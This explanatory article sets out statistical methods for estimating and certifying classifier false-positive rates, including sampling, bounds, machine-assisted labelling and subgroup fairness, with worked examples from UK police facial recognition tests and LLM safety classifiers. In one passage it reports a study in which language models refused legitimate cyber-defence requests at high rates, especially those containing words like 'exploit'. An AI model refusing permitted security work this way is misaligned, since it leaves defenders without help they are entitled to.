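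IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the Home Office is considering later use at transport hubs and public events, where crowds and lighting differ from those at a ferry port. A binomial interval does not account for these differences. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports a much larger sample from London, where rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces with one false match. The estimated rate there is 0.0002%, with an upper bound of about 0.001%. This bound is about forty times lower than the one from Holyhead in November, but it applies to London's stations, with the threshold and watchlist that the rail police used.

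### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Many testers have to choose the threshold as well as measure the rate. A common method is to lower the threshold until the share of negatives flagged in a sample reaches the FPR limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them negative, with a limit of 5%. In about half of the data sets, the chosen threshold had a true FPR above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

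Setting the threshold at the score that 5% of sampled negatives exceed treats an estimate as if it were an upper bound. About half the time, that score is lower than the score that 5% of the whole negative population exceeds, and the classifier then flags more than 5% of negatives in use.

Tong and colleagues' remedy, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that produces scores. The user sets a limit α on the FPR and a tolerated probability δ that the true FPR exceeds the limit, then proceeds as follows:

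1. Set aside n negatives that play no part in training the classifier.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest, t(1) to t(n).
3. For each rank k, compute v(k), the sum of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) over all j from k to n.
4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and flag every future case that scores above t(k).

Suppose exactly a share α of the negative population scores above q. The FPR is over the limit only if t(k) is below q, which requires at least k of the n scores to be below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, so the probability that at least k are below q is the binomial sum v(k). No assumption is needed about the shape of the score distribution or the type of classifier.

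With α and δ both at 5% and 1,000 held-out negatives, the algorithm picks a threshold that flags 38 of the negatives, while the common method would allow 50. The stricter threshold also misses more true positives. The calculation reverses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound by starting from the limit and finding how many errors the sample may contain. For a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 negatives, the maximum is 4, as in the table of passing scores above.

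The algorithm needs a minimum number of negatives. The strictest threshold it can choose is the highest score in the sample, and the false-positive rate at that threshold exceeds α with probability (1 − α)^n. To keep this probability at or below δ, n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α), which is 59 for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The rule of three comes from the same equation, so a limit of 0.1% again requires 2,995 negatives. (Tong and colleagues swap the numbers in their two other examples. By their formula, a 10% limit at 95% confidence requires 29 negatives, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence requires 45.) According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), the minimum applies only to the held-out negatives. The guarantee requires no particular amount of training data.

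Researchers still use the rule. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to classifiers for data in multi-dimensional arrays, with 10% as the default for both α and δ. The rule assumes correct labels, and *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that labelling errors can make the threshold stricter than necessary. It also assumes that future negatives come from the same population as the held-out ones, so a threshold set on public chat logs carries no guarantee when the classifier is used in a hospital.

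The guarantee also does not cover a tester who compares many classifiers and keeps the best. If twenty versions of a classifier each have a true FPR of exactly 0.1% and each is tested on a separate sample of 2,995 negatives, any one version has a 5% chance of making no errors, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will make none. If all twenty are tested on the same negatives, they will tend to err on the same messages, so the chance will be lower, though still usually above 5%. The tester can avoid the problem by choosing a version on one sample and measuring its FPR on another.

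### Several messages from the same user

All the bounds so far assume independent cases, but false flags cluster by user, as they do by session. Let ρ be the correlation between false flags on two harmless messages from the same user. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that the classifier flags one of these messages given that it has flagged the other.

If each user contributes m messages, the variance of the number of errors per user is

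m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first term is the variance for independent messages, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of messages. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing the number of messages by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent messages that would give the same precision.

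Take 10,000 messages from 500 users, with 20 messages each and ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the effective sample size is about 2,080. If the classifier makes no errors on them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.14% instead of 0.03%, so the sample can't show that the FPR is below 0.1%. If it makes 5 errors, the estimate is still 0.05%, but the 95% interval widens to roughly 0.001% to 0.27%. (The design effect corrects the variance, so these bounds are approximate. For an error-free sample they are slightly too cautious.)

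The design effect is even larger when some users send many more messages than others. Suppose ten heavy users sent 500 messages each and the other 490 users sent about ten each. In the formula, m then becomes the sum of the squared message counts divided by the total number of messages, which is about 255. The design effect rises to 52, so the 10,000 messages give only as much precision as fewer than 200 independent messages would.

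ρ is hard to estimate because a sample with five errors contains very little information about how errors cluster, and a sample with no errors contains none. Bowyer and colleagues tested a standard correction that adds up the observed correlations within each cluster, but with few data its intervals still missed the true rate too often. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size. A tester without such a model can take ρ from an earlier test with more errors, or assume the worst case of ρ = 1, where each of the 500 users in the equal-sized example counts as one case.

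It is usually easier to avoid clusters when drawing the sample. On a large service, 10,000 messages drawn at random from all traffic will include few users more than once or twice. Taking one message from every user would also remove the correlation, but it would weight light and heavy users equally and so measure a different rate.

At Holyhead the clusters could be families who look alike, lorry drivers who cross several times a month, or passengers the camera counted twice. The November sample had 7,512 faces, and the 0.1% target requires 2,995 independent ones, so the sample was large enough to meet the target with a design effect of up to 2.5. If the camera had counted every passenger twice with the same result each time, the design effect would be 2 and the upper bound would be 0.08%.

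## Getting enough labels when errors are rare

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a reviewer labeling randomly chosen harmless messages reads about 2,000 for every false positive found. Choosing which messages to read can reduce that number by orders of magnitude, but most ways of choosing bias the sample, so the estimated rate needs a correction.

### Auditing the flagged cases

A messaging service handles 10 million messages in a month, and its classifier flags 5,000 of them. Reviewers draw 400 of the flags at random and audit them, which means reading each message carefully to decide whether the flag was right. They find that 320, or 80%, are harmless. The month's flags therefore include about 4,000 false positives:

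FPR ≈ 5,000 × 80% / 10,000,000 = 0.04%

The service has an exact count of its flags, so the uncertainty comes from the audit. The 95% Wilson interval for 320 out of 400 is 75.8% to 83.6%, which puts the FPR between 0.038% and 0.042%. This FPR range describes that month's messages. For later messages from the same traffic, it should be about 15% wider because the number of flags also varies by chance. Reviewers who sampled from all traffic instead would need about 4 million labels for the same precision. With 400, they would most likely find no false positives.

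The formula divides by all messages instead of only the truly negative ones, as Wróbel and colleagues did for Bielik Guard, and the resulting error is again small. The audit implies about 1,000 true positives among the flags. Even if the classifier had missed another 100,000 harmful messages, the FPR would be 4,000/9,899,000, or 0.0404%.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is far more sensitive to missed messages. It is 91% if the classifier missed 100 harmful messages and 1% if it missed 100,000. Reviewers cannot distinguish these cases by auditing flags alone, so they also have to search the 9,995,000 unflagged messages. If they label 10,000 of those at random and find nothing harmful, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 3,000 missed messages, which would mean a TPR of 25%. Where positives are common, as in a specialist clinic, estimating the FPR also requires labels on unflagged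 cases, because the number of negatives is well below the total.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers can get a more precise estimate from the same 400 labels by using the classifier's scores. Of the 5,000 flags, say 4,000 scored just above the threshold and 95% of those are harmless, while the other 1,000 scored much higher and only 20% are harmless. The overall share is still 80%. A random sample may contain too many high scores by chance, which pulls the estimate down. Stratified sampling removes that source of error by fixing in advance how many labels go to each score range, or stratum.

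The table compares three ways to allocate the labels. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated harmless share and the true share over repeated samples.

| Design | Labels on low-scoring flags | Labels on high-scoring flags | Standard error | Random labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 320 | about 80 | 2.0 points | 400 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 320 | 80 | 1.3 points | about 910 |
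| Stratified, best split | 274 | 126 | 1.3 points | about 990 |

The best split gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. High-scoring flags get extra labels because they are a more even mix of harmless and harmful cases. The gain over the proportional design is small here, and the reviewers would need a rough estimate of the harmless share in each stratum beforehand.

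Uneven sampling also requires weights. Under the best split, each labelled low-scoring flag stands for 14.6 flags and each labelled high-scoring one for 7.9. If reviewers find 260 and 25 harmless ones, the estimate is 260 × 14.6 + 25 × 7.9, or about 3,990 false positives. Someone who forgot the weights would take 285 out of 400 and arrive at about 3,560. The general rule, inverse probability weighting, works for any sampling scheme with known probabilities:

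estimated false positives = sum, over every false positive found, of 1 / (probability of labelling that case)

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) states two conditions for such weights. Every case must have a real chance of receiving a label, and among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to label must not depend on the true label. An audit of flags that users appealed breaks the second condition, because people whose messages were harmless have more reason to appeal.

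Very small sampling probabilities make the estimate unstable. In a search for missed positives, reviewers might label 1 in 100 of the 50,000 unflagged messages closest to the threshold and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, about 1,500 labels in all. If they found ten harmful messages near the threshold, that would imply 1,000 missed ones. A single harmful message found among the rest would add 10,000 to that estimate.

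### Active testing

Score ranges are a crude guide to where the errors are. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose each case to label in light of the labels collected so far:

1. Train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct labels.
2. For every unlabelled case, compute the loss (a measure of error) that the surrogate's predictions imply for the model under test.
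3. Draw the next case at random, with probability proportional to that expected loss.
4. Label it, retrain the surrogate if time allows, and repeat.
5. Average the observed losses, using weights that undo the uneven sampling.

For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases, the weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the procedure drew that case. At that step N − m + 1 cases remain, so uniform sampling makes q equal to 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight equal to 1. A case with a higher probability gets a lower weight. The weighted average is unbiased with any surrogate, provided that every remaining case has some chance of selection. Its variance depends heavily on the surrogate. With perfect knowledge of every loss, one label would be enough to find the average exactly.

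Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on two simpler sets of images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object. But when they trained a network on only 250 images and used its own uncertainty to choose the test cases, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, which takes less compute and makes different mistakes from the network.

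In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that the 2021 method did worse than random sampling on both of their image datasets, one of which was CIFAR-100. They ran 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels each. They think their surrogate tracked the true losses poorly. On CIFAR-100, the method halved the number of labels needed in one paper and increased it in the other, but the two papers used different classifiers and surrogates.

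For false positives, the loss is 1 if a message is harmless and flagged, and 0 otherwise. Unflagged messages have no loss, so all the labels should go to flags. The sampling rule that Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use then chooses each flag with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is wrong. For the 5,000 flags above, this gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. That is better than random sampling but worse than simple stratification, because the number of labels in each score range again varies by chance. Kossen and colleagues suggest running active testing inside each stratum.

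### Prediction-powered inference

A language model could label all 5,000 flags at little cost, but its share of harmless flags would include its own biases. Prediction-powered inference keeps the large number of machine labels and uses a small human-labelled sample to remove the bias. For the audit, it could go as follows:

1. The language model labels all 5,000 flags and rates 78% of them harmless.
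2. Reviewers label 400 flags at random and find 80% harmless.
3. On those same 400 flags, the language model's share is 76%.
4. The estimate is 80% + ω × (78% − 76%).

The share of flags that the machine labels harmless is two percentage points lower in the sample than in the full set, so the human figure is probably a little low too. The multiplier ω, which is the covariance of the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels, determines how much of that difference to add to the human figure. If the human and machine labels have a correlation of 0.8, which here means they agree on about 93% of flags, ω is about 0.77 and the estimate is 81.5%. The standard error falls from 2.0 to 1.3 points, which is what reviewers would achieve by labelling about 970 flags without the machine labels.

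A machine labeller that is too lenient has the same bias on the sample and the full set, so the bias cancels in the subtraction. If its labels are unrelated to the human labels, ω is close to zero and the result is close to the estimate from human labels alone.

Zou and colleagues extend the method to the FPR. Most earlier versions covered quantities such as averages and regression coefficients, while the FPR is a ratio whose denominator also depends on the unknown labels. Their estimator uses f, the machine's probability that a case is positive:

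machine FPR = sum of (1 − f) over flagged cases / sum of (1 − f) over all cases

estimate = human FPR + ω × (machine FPR on all cases − machine FPR on human-labelled cases)

In large samples, the variance equals the human-only estimate's variance multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N). Here n is the number of human-labelled cases, N is the number of unlabelled cases, and ρ is the correlation between a case's effect on the human figure and its effect on the machine figure. The factor can't exceed 1, so with a well-chosen ω, the machine labels never increase the variance in large samples.

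Zou and colleagues tested this on simulated data. Each case had a score to evaluate, five other measurements and a true label that depended on some of them in a complicated way. They gave the estimator 1,000 labelled cases and between 1,250 and 100,000 unlabelled ones, and repeated the experiment 2,500 times with each of five machine labellers. One labeller used the exact probability that a case was positive. Three were random forests, of which one used all the measurements, one used some of the relevant ones and one used only irrelevant ones. The fifth produced random numbers.

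The exact probabilities reduced the standard error most, and the forest with all the measurements did almost as well. More unlabelled cases also helped. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Surprisingly, random numbers also improved the FPR estimate somewhat, though they did not improve a plain average of the labels. This follows from the formula. If f is unrelated to the case, the machine FPR is roughly the flag rate, which can be estimated precisely from a large unlabelled set even when that set gives no information about which flags are wrong. An audit of flags already has this benefit because it uses the exact flag count.

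In a second test, they used the density of Portuguese wines to tell red from white, with white as the negative class. They gave each wine a 20% or 30% chance of keeping its label, depending on its quality rating, and weighted the labels accordingly.

| Method | Estimated FPR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled wines only | 9.7% | 1.11 points |
| With machine labels for all wines | 11.0% | 0.54 points |
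| True labels for all wines | 11.1% | 0.54 points |

Halving the standard error normally takes four times as many labels. But the machine labeller was nearly perfect at telling red from white, and an FPR of 11% is not rare. The theory applies to large samples with many errors. If the FPR is 0.04%, two out of three random samples of 1,000 harmless messages contain no false positives, so ω cannot be estimated from them. When errors are rare, a tester should therefore apply the method to the flagged messages, where false positives are common, and then multiply the result by the flag rate.

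According to Zou and colleagues, the classifier's own scores can serve as the machine labels, so a tester doesn't need a second model. The labels have to be scores between 0 and 1, because yes-or-no flags would make the machine FPR zero on every dataset and eliminate the correction.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine machine labels with active testing. They take the loss that each machine label implies and subtract the average of these losses over the whole pool. They then subtract a multiple of the result from the true loss, and choose cases to label where the remainder is likely to be large. The method beat random sampling in all but one comparison on images, and its confidence intervals reached the intended coverage with the same number of labels or fewer. The experiments measured average losses and did not test the method on false-positive rates.

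### Correcting for an imperfect labeller

When reviewers or models make mistakes at known rates, the tester can correct the total with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the true share of flags that are harmless. The labeller's sensitivity is the share of harmless flags that it labels harmless, and its specificity is the share of harmful flags that it labels harmful. Then

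observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity for harmless messages rates 50% of flagged messages harmless, the corrected share is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30/0.75, or 40%. With 5,000 flags among 10 million messages, this correction lowers the estimated FPR from 0.025% to 0.02%.

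The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.75 makes the standard error a third larger, and the error rates used in the correction are themselves estimates, which adds further uncertainty. If the specificity comes from a check on 50 harmful flags, its uncertainty alone adds about 9 points on either side of the 40%.

The correction fails if the labeller's error rates change. Suppose people start to disguise harmful requests and the specificity drops to 60%, while the true harmless share stays at 40%. The labeller now rates 0.95 × 40% + 0.40 × 60% = 62% of flags harmless. With the old error rates, the formula returns 56% instead of 40%, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. Error rates measured on random messages are also unreliable for flags, because flagged harmless messages tend to be the confusing ones. Prediction-powered inference doesn't rely on old error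 rates, because it uses human labels on a sample of current flags to measure the machine's bias, but it treats those labels as correct.

Sometimes developers have no human labels and use other classifiers as judges. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes safety classifiers that read a language model's internal states as it generates text. To score four detectors on newly generated responses, the developers compared each detector's output with the majority vote of the other three. If all four flag the same harmless response, this method counts all four flags as correct.

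### Test sets that contain real positives

A common way to avoid labelling is to run the classifier on data that should be harmless and count every flag as an error. Ant Group did this with five public datasets of mathematics problems, programming tasks, science questions and general instructions. Its classifier for the larger of two language models flagged an average of 0.08% of the questions and 0.01% of the model's answers across the five datasets. The company calls these rates "apparent FPRs" because nobody has exhaustively checked the datasets, which may contain a few unsafe items.

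An apparent FPR is the share of examples a classifier flags in data presumed to contain no harmful ones. If 0.1% of the questions were actually harmful and the classifier caught 90% of them, those correct flags would amount to 0.09% of all questions, which is more than the entire reported average. A classifier that caught only half of the harmful questions would have a lower apparent FPR. Measuring a lower true FPR therefore requires a test set with fewer harmful questions in it.

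Auditing the flagged items solves the problem with little labeling. Most of Ant Group's flags on questions came from databricks-dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 instructions. The classifier flagged 0.25% of them, or roughly 38 if the test used the full set. If reviewers judged ten of those to be harmful, the FPR on that dataset would fall to about 0.19%.

### When blocking hides the answer

Reviewers can read a blocked message, but a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Suppose a bank blocks 5,000 of 10 million payments, 600 customers complain, and an investigation finds that 570 of their payments were legitimate and 30 were fraudulent. The number of false positives is then between 570 and 4,970, and the FPR is between 0.006% and 0.050%. The legitimate share of all blocked payments is probably lower than the 95% found among the complaints, because fraudsters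 seldom complain.

The bank could narrow the range by letting through a random 2% of flagged payments, or 100 payments. If 85 of them prove legitimate, the FPR is about 0.043%, with an interval from 0.038% to 0.045%, but the other 15 are frauds that succeed. Releasing fewer of the high-scoring payments would let fewer frauds through, and inverse probability weights would correct the estimate for the uneven release. But if the bank never releases the highest-scoring payments, it learns nothing about the false positives among them.

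If a single wrong release could do serious harm, random release may be unacceptable. A shadow run before launch gives the same information, but it lets every harmful case through while it lasts.

With language models, developers can sometimes find out how a blocked answer would have continued. Ant Group took 500 questions, each with a partial answer that was still safe, and recorded its classifier's score for each partial answer. The language model then wrote eight continuations of each, and another classifier judged whether they were safe. In the group with the highest scores, 43% of continuations were unsafe, compared with about 2% in the lowest group. Blocking at the highest scores would have cut off a harmless continuation 57% of the time. That share doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because Ant Group took 350 of the 500 partial answers from unsafe examples. It also depends on the judging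 classifier's errors.

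## Comparing subgroups

A classifier can have an FPR of 0.1% over all harmless traffic and still flag 10% of the harmless messages from one group. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so a group's share of the negatives times its own FPR can't exceed the total. This gives a share bound:

FPR of a group ≤ overall FPR / group's share of the negative population

| Group's share of negatives | Highest possible FPR if the overall FPR is 0.1% |
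|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

A group's FPR reaches its limit only if the group receives every false positive. A tester with only a sample should divide the upper bound on the overall rate, not the estimate, by the group's share of negatives. For 5 errors in 10,000 negatives, that upper bound is 0.105%, so a group with 1% of the negatives could have an FPR of up to 10.5%. The share bound holds for all groups of a given size at once because it relies on a single estimate of the overall rate.

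The falsely flagged messages, plus enough others to make up the share, always form a set that reaches the limit, but nobody could pick out that set in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2021) therefore considers only groups that chosen traits can describe, such as age, language or message length. Its method trains a second model to predict the error rate for each combination of traits, then averages that rate over the worst part of the population, whose size the tester sets.

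Suppose 60% of harmless messages come from user groups with an FPR of 0.02%, 30% from groups with 0.1%, 8% from groups with 0.4% and 2% from groups with 1.3%. The overall FPR is 0.1%. The worst 1% of messages has an FPR of 1.3%, far below the 10% that the share bound allows, and the worst 5% has an FPR of 0.76% instead of 2%. These lower figures depend on the recorded traits and on the second model. If the classifier errs on a dialect that nobody recorded, the method can miss the problem. A sample with only five false positives also gives the second model almost nothing to learn from.

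### Naming the groups in advance

In the same sample of 10,000 negatives with 5 errors, a group of 100 messages that contains one of the errors has a measured FPR of 1%, which is 20 times the overall rate. Any group of that size has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one error even if the true FPR is the same for every group. A tester who checks 50 unrelated traits will therefore find, on average, two or three such groups by chance. The remedy is to list the groups before seeing any results and to treat later discoveries as hypotheses to test on a new sample.

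Subgroups can be types of task or wording as well as groups of people. In Campbell's study of cyber-defence requests, the language models' refusal rates varied by task, from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening. They also varied with wording, which a comparison of tasks alone would not have shown. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload". Log analysis involves few of those terms, so vocabulary may explain part of the gap between tasks. Removing statements that the user had permission, such as "I'm on the blue team", lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%.

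Reports of group rates should include group sizes, because the same rate is less certain in a smaller group. Campbell's summary gives no counts for each task, so the 43.8% refusal rate could be 7 refusals in 16 requests, with a 95% interval from 20% to 70%, or 263 in 600, with an interval from 40% to 48%.

### How many negatives each group needs

If a classifier produces no false positives on 2,995 negatives from a single group, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate for that group is below 0.1%. When several groups are tested, each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low grows quickly with the number of groups. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups and computes each bound at that stricter level, so that all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

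| Groups | Chance that some uncorrected bound is too low | Error-free negatives per group for a 0.1% limit, corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5% | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 6 | up to 26% | 4,786 | 28,716 |
| 24 | up to 71% | 6,171 | 148,104 |

The second column assumes separate samples for the groups, but the correction also works for overlapping groups, such as women and people under 30. With 24 groups, the correction only about doubles the number of negatives each group needs. The total number grows mostly because every group must have enough negatives.

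A random sample must be very large to include enough negatives from a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the negatives, getting 4,786 from it takes a random sample of about 480,000. Sampling each group separately requires far fewer negatives, and the overall rate can then be computed with the mixture formula.

No correction is necessary if an operator approves the classifier only when every group's bound is below the limit. A group whose true false-positive rate is above the limit passes its own test at most 5% of the time, and requiring other groups to pass can only make approval less likely. The correction matters when people read the bounds one by one, for instance to announce which groups are safe.

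Detecting a difference between two subgroups' FPRs takes more data than bounding the FPR of one. If one group's FPR is 0.1% and another's is 0.2%, a tester needs roughly 23,500 negatives from each to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.

### Pooling information across small groups

Some groups will never have thousands of negatives. A hierarchical model treats the groups' false-positive rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and spread from all groups together. It then pulls each group's estimate towards the mean, strongly for groups with few negatives and very little for groups with many.

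Suppose the estimated distribution has a mean of 0.1% and carries as much information as 2,000 extra negatives with 2 errors. In the standard version of the model, which uses a beta distribution, each group's estimate is then (errors + 2) / (negatives + 2,000).

| Group's data | Estimate from the group alone | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in 500 | 0.60% | 0.20% |
| no errors in 500 | 0% | 0.08% |
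| 300 errors in 50,000 | 0.60% | 0.58% |

The hierarchical model lowers the one-sided 95% upper bound for the group with 3 errors in 500 from about 1.5% to 0.37%. The lower bound depends on the assumption that this group resembles the others. If the group's true rate is 0.6%, the model's estimate will usually be near 0.2%, and the group with the highest error rate will look almost average. A tester can use the hierarchical estimates to decide which groups to sample more heavily, but should use a group's own data to certify a limit for it.

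### Combinations of traits in the police database test

British police search for unknown suspects by comparing a photo with the custody photos in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the database has more than 19 million of these photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm used for these searches. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 custody photos, so any candidate scoring above the threshold was a false positive. The test database had equal numbers of photos for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups.

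| Threshold | All | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women | Correct matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At 0.80, the FPR was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people, but both figures understate how badly the algorithm did on Black women. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, below the overall average. Among Asian participants, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though the difference could easily be chance. Excluding Black participants, the FPR was about 1.2% for women and 1.9% for men, so the higher overall rate for women came entirely from Black women. A tester who compared the sexes and the ethnic groups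 separately would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

The National Physical Laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons, judging it unnecessary. It ran six main tests at threshold 0.80: one each for sex, ethnicity and age, and one between the sexes within each ethnic group. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below 0.0083. The differences by ethnicity, by age, and between Black men and Black women would remain significant by a wide margin, but the overall difference between the sexes (p = 0.025) would not.

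The difference in false-positive rates between white and Black participants is well established, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The average rate for white participants and its standard error are both 0.04%, and the two are equal when one person accounts for all of a group's false positives. The ratio between the rates for Black and white participants (5.5% to 0.04%, or nearly 140 to 1) therefore depends on a single white volunteer. At a threshold of 0.70, where every group has many errors, the ratio is about 4 to 1.

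An overall rate from police work would have hidden most of this. If the people in the search photos had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people in the arrest figures the laboratory cites, Black women would appear in 1.0% of searches. With the group rates measured at 0.80, the overall FPR would be about 0.55% instead of 2.7%, and Black women would account for 18% of the false positives. Under the share bound, that overall rate would be compatible with an FPR as high as 54% for Black women.

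A false positive harms someone in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search photo, whom officers may then treat as a suspect. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises a police inspectorate review that the Home Secretary ordered in November 2025. According to that account, police leaders learned of the problem from the laboratory in 2024 and raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. They told chief constables in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month after forces complained. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. They also found that forces often lacked the records to evaluate how they used the searches. Without records of outcomes by group, nobody can compute the FPR in use.

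### When a difference is not significant

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two groups had the same rate. With few errors, hardly any data would be surprising, so a non-significant result can come from equal rates or from too little data to detect a difference. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested the live system that Essex Police uses, illustrates this problem. The laboratory used the software to compare the faces of 401 participants with 180,000 custody photos of other people. The faces came from 2022 video in which each participant walked past police cameras about ten times.

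| Threshold | False alerts | People they fell on | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Difference by ethnicity and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% | significant |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% | significant |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% | not significant |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.18% | 0.33% | not significant |

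Essex Police uses a setting of 55. The group averages and sizes imply that one Black woman triggered five of the seven false alerts at that setting, on half of her ten walks. One Black man and one Asian man triggered the other two. The laboratory acknowledges that seven alerts are too few to reveal differences between groups. Yet under its criteria, the system is "equitable" at 55 because the test found no significant difference, and is not equitable at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. This rule makes a smaller test easier to pass, and almost any system would pass a test with 40 participants.

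The groups rank in the same order at every threshold where at least two of the three ethnic groups have errors. The change between thresholds 50 and 55 therefore most likely occurs because too few errors remain to detect the bias, not because the bias disappeared, although a higher threshold could in principle reduce one group's errors more than another's.

A tester who wants evidence of equality has to choose a margin beforehand, for instance 0.05 percentage points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. The usual version of this equivalence test uses a 90% interval. If two groups both have a true FPR of 0.1%, it takes about 68,000 negatives from each to have an 80% chance of success, nearly three times as many as detecting a doubling. For Black participants at threshold 55, the standard error of 0.46 points gives an upper limit of roughly 1.4% on the 95% interval,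 and the white rate was zero, so differences of more than a percentage point remain possible. (With only two Black people contributing errors, that interval is crude.)

The Home Office has made a similar inference about the algorithm that will replace Cognitec's, saying it "has no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports an FPR of 0% for all groups over a range of thresholds. These zeros are much better than 9.9%, but how strongly they support the Home Office's claim depends on the size of each group. The Cognitec test included 60 Black women, with about ten searches each. If there had been no errors among them, the upper bound on their FPR would be 0.5% if the searches were independent and 4.9%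 if each woman's searches all had the same result.

### Six false matches in Chelmsford

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested the Essex system with 188 actors who walked past police vans in Chelmsford. Black participants made up 536 of the 2,251 observations (23.8%) but four of the six false matches, according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. The researchers said the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but called it suggestive rather than conclusive.

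If each false match had independently had a 23.8% chance of falling on a Black participant, the probability of four or more out of six would be

15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762² + 6 × 0.238⁵ × 0.762 + 0.238⁶ = 0.032

A probability of 3.2% is below the usual 5% cut-off, but small changes move it well above.

| Change to the calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| Two of the four matches fell on the same person and count once | 9% |
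| The researchers would have remarked on an imbalance in any of four ethnic groups | up to 13% |
| One of the four matches had fallen on someone else | 15% |

In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth refer to six people, which would mean that no one was counted twice. The calculation also assumes that Black participants accounted for 23.8% of the walks by people who were not on the watchlist. Only those walks belong in the denominator of an FPR.

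The estimate is very imprecise. The false-match rate was 4/536 for Black participants and 2/1,715 for everyone else, a ratio of 6.4, with an exact 95% interval from 0.9 to about 70. With only six false matches, many real differences would also have gone undetected. If the system truly misidentified Black people twice as often as others, a result at least this lopsided would occur only 16% of the time.

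Black participants nevertheless received most of the false matches in both studies. In the laboratory's data, they were far more numerous among the errors at lower thresholds. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) claims that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This contradicts the Cambridge researchers' wording and is true of the laboratory's study only at the higher thresholds.

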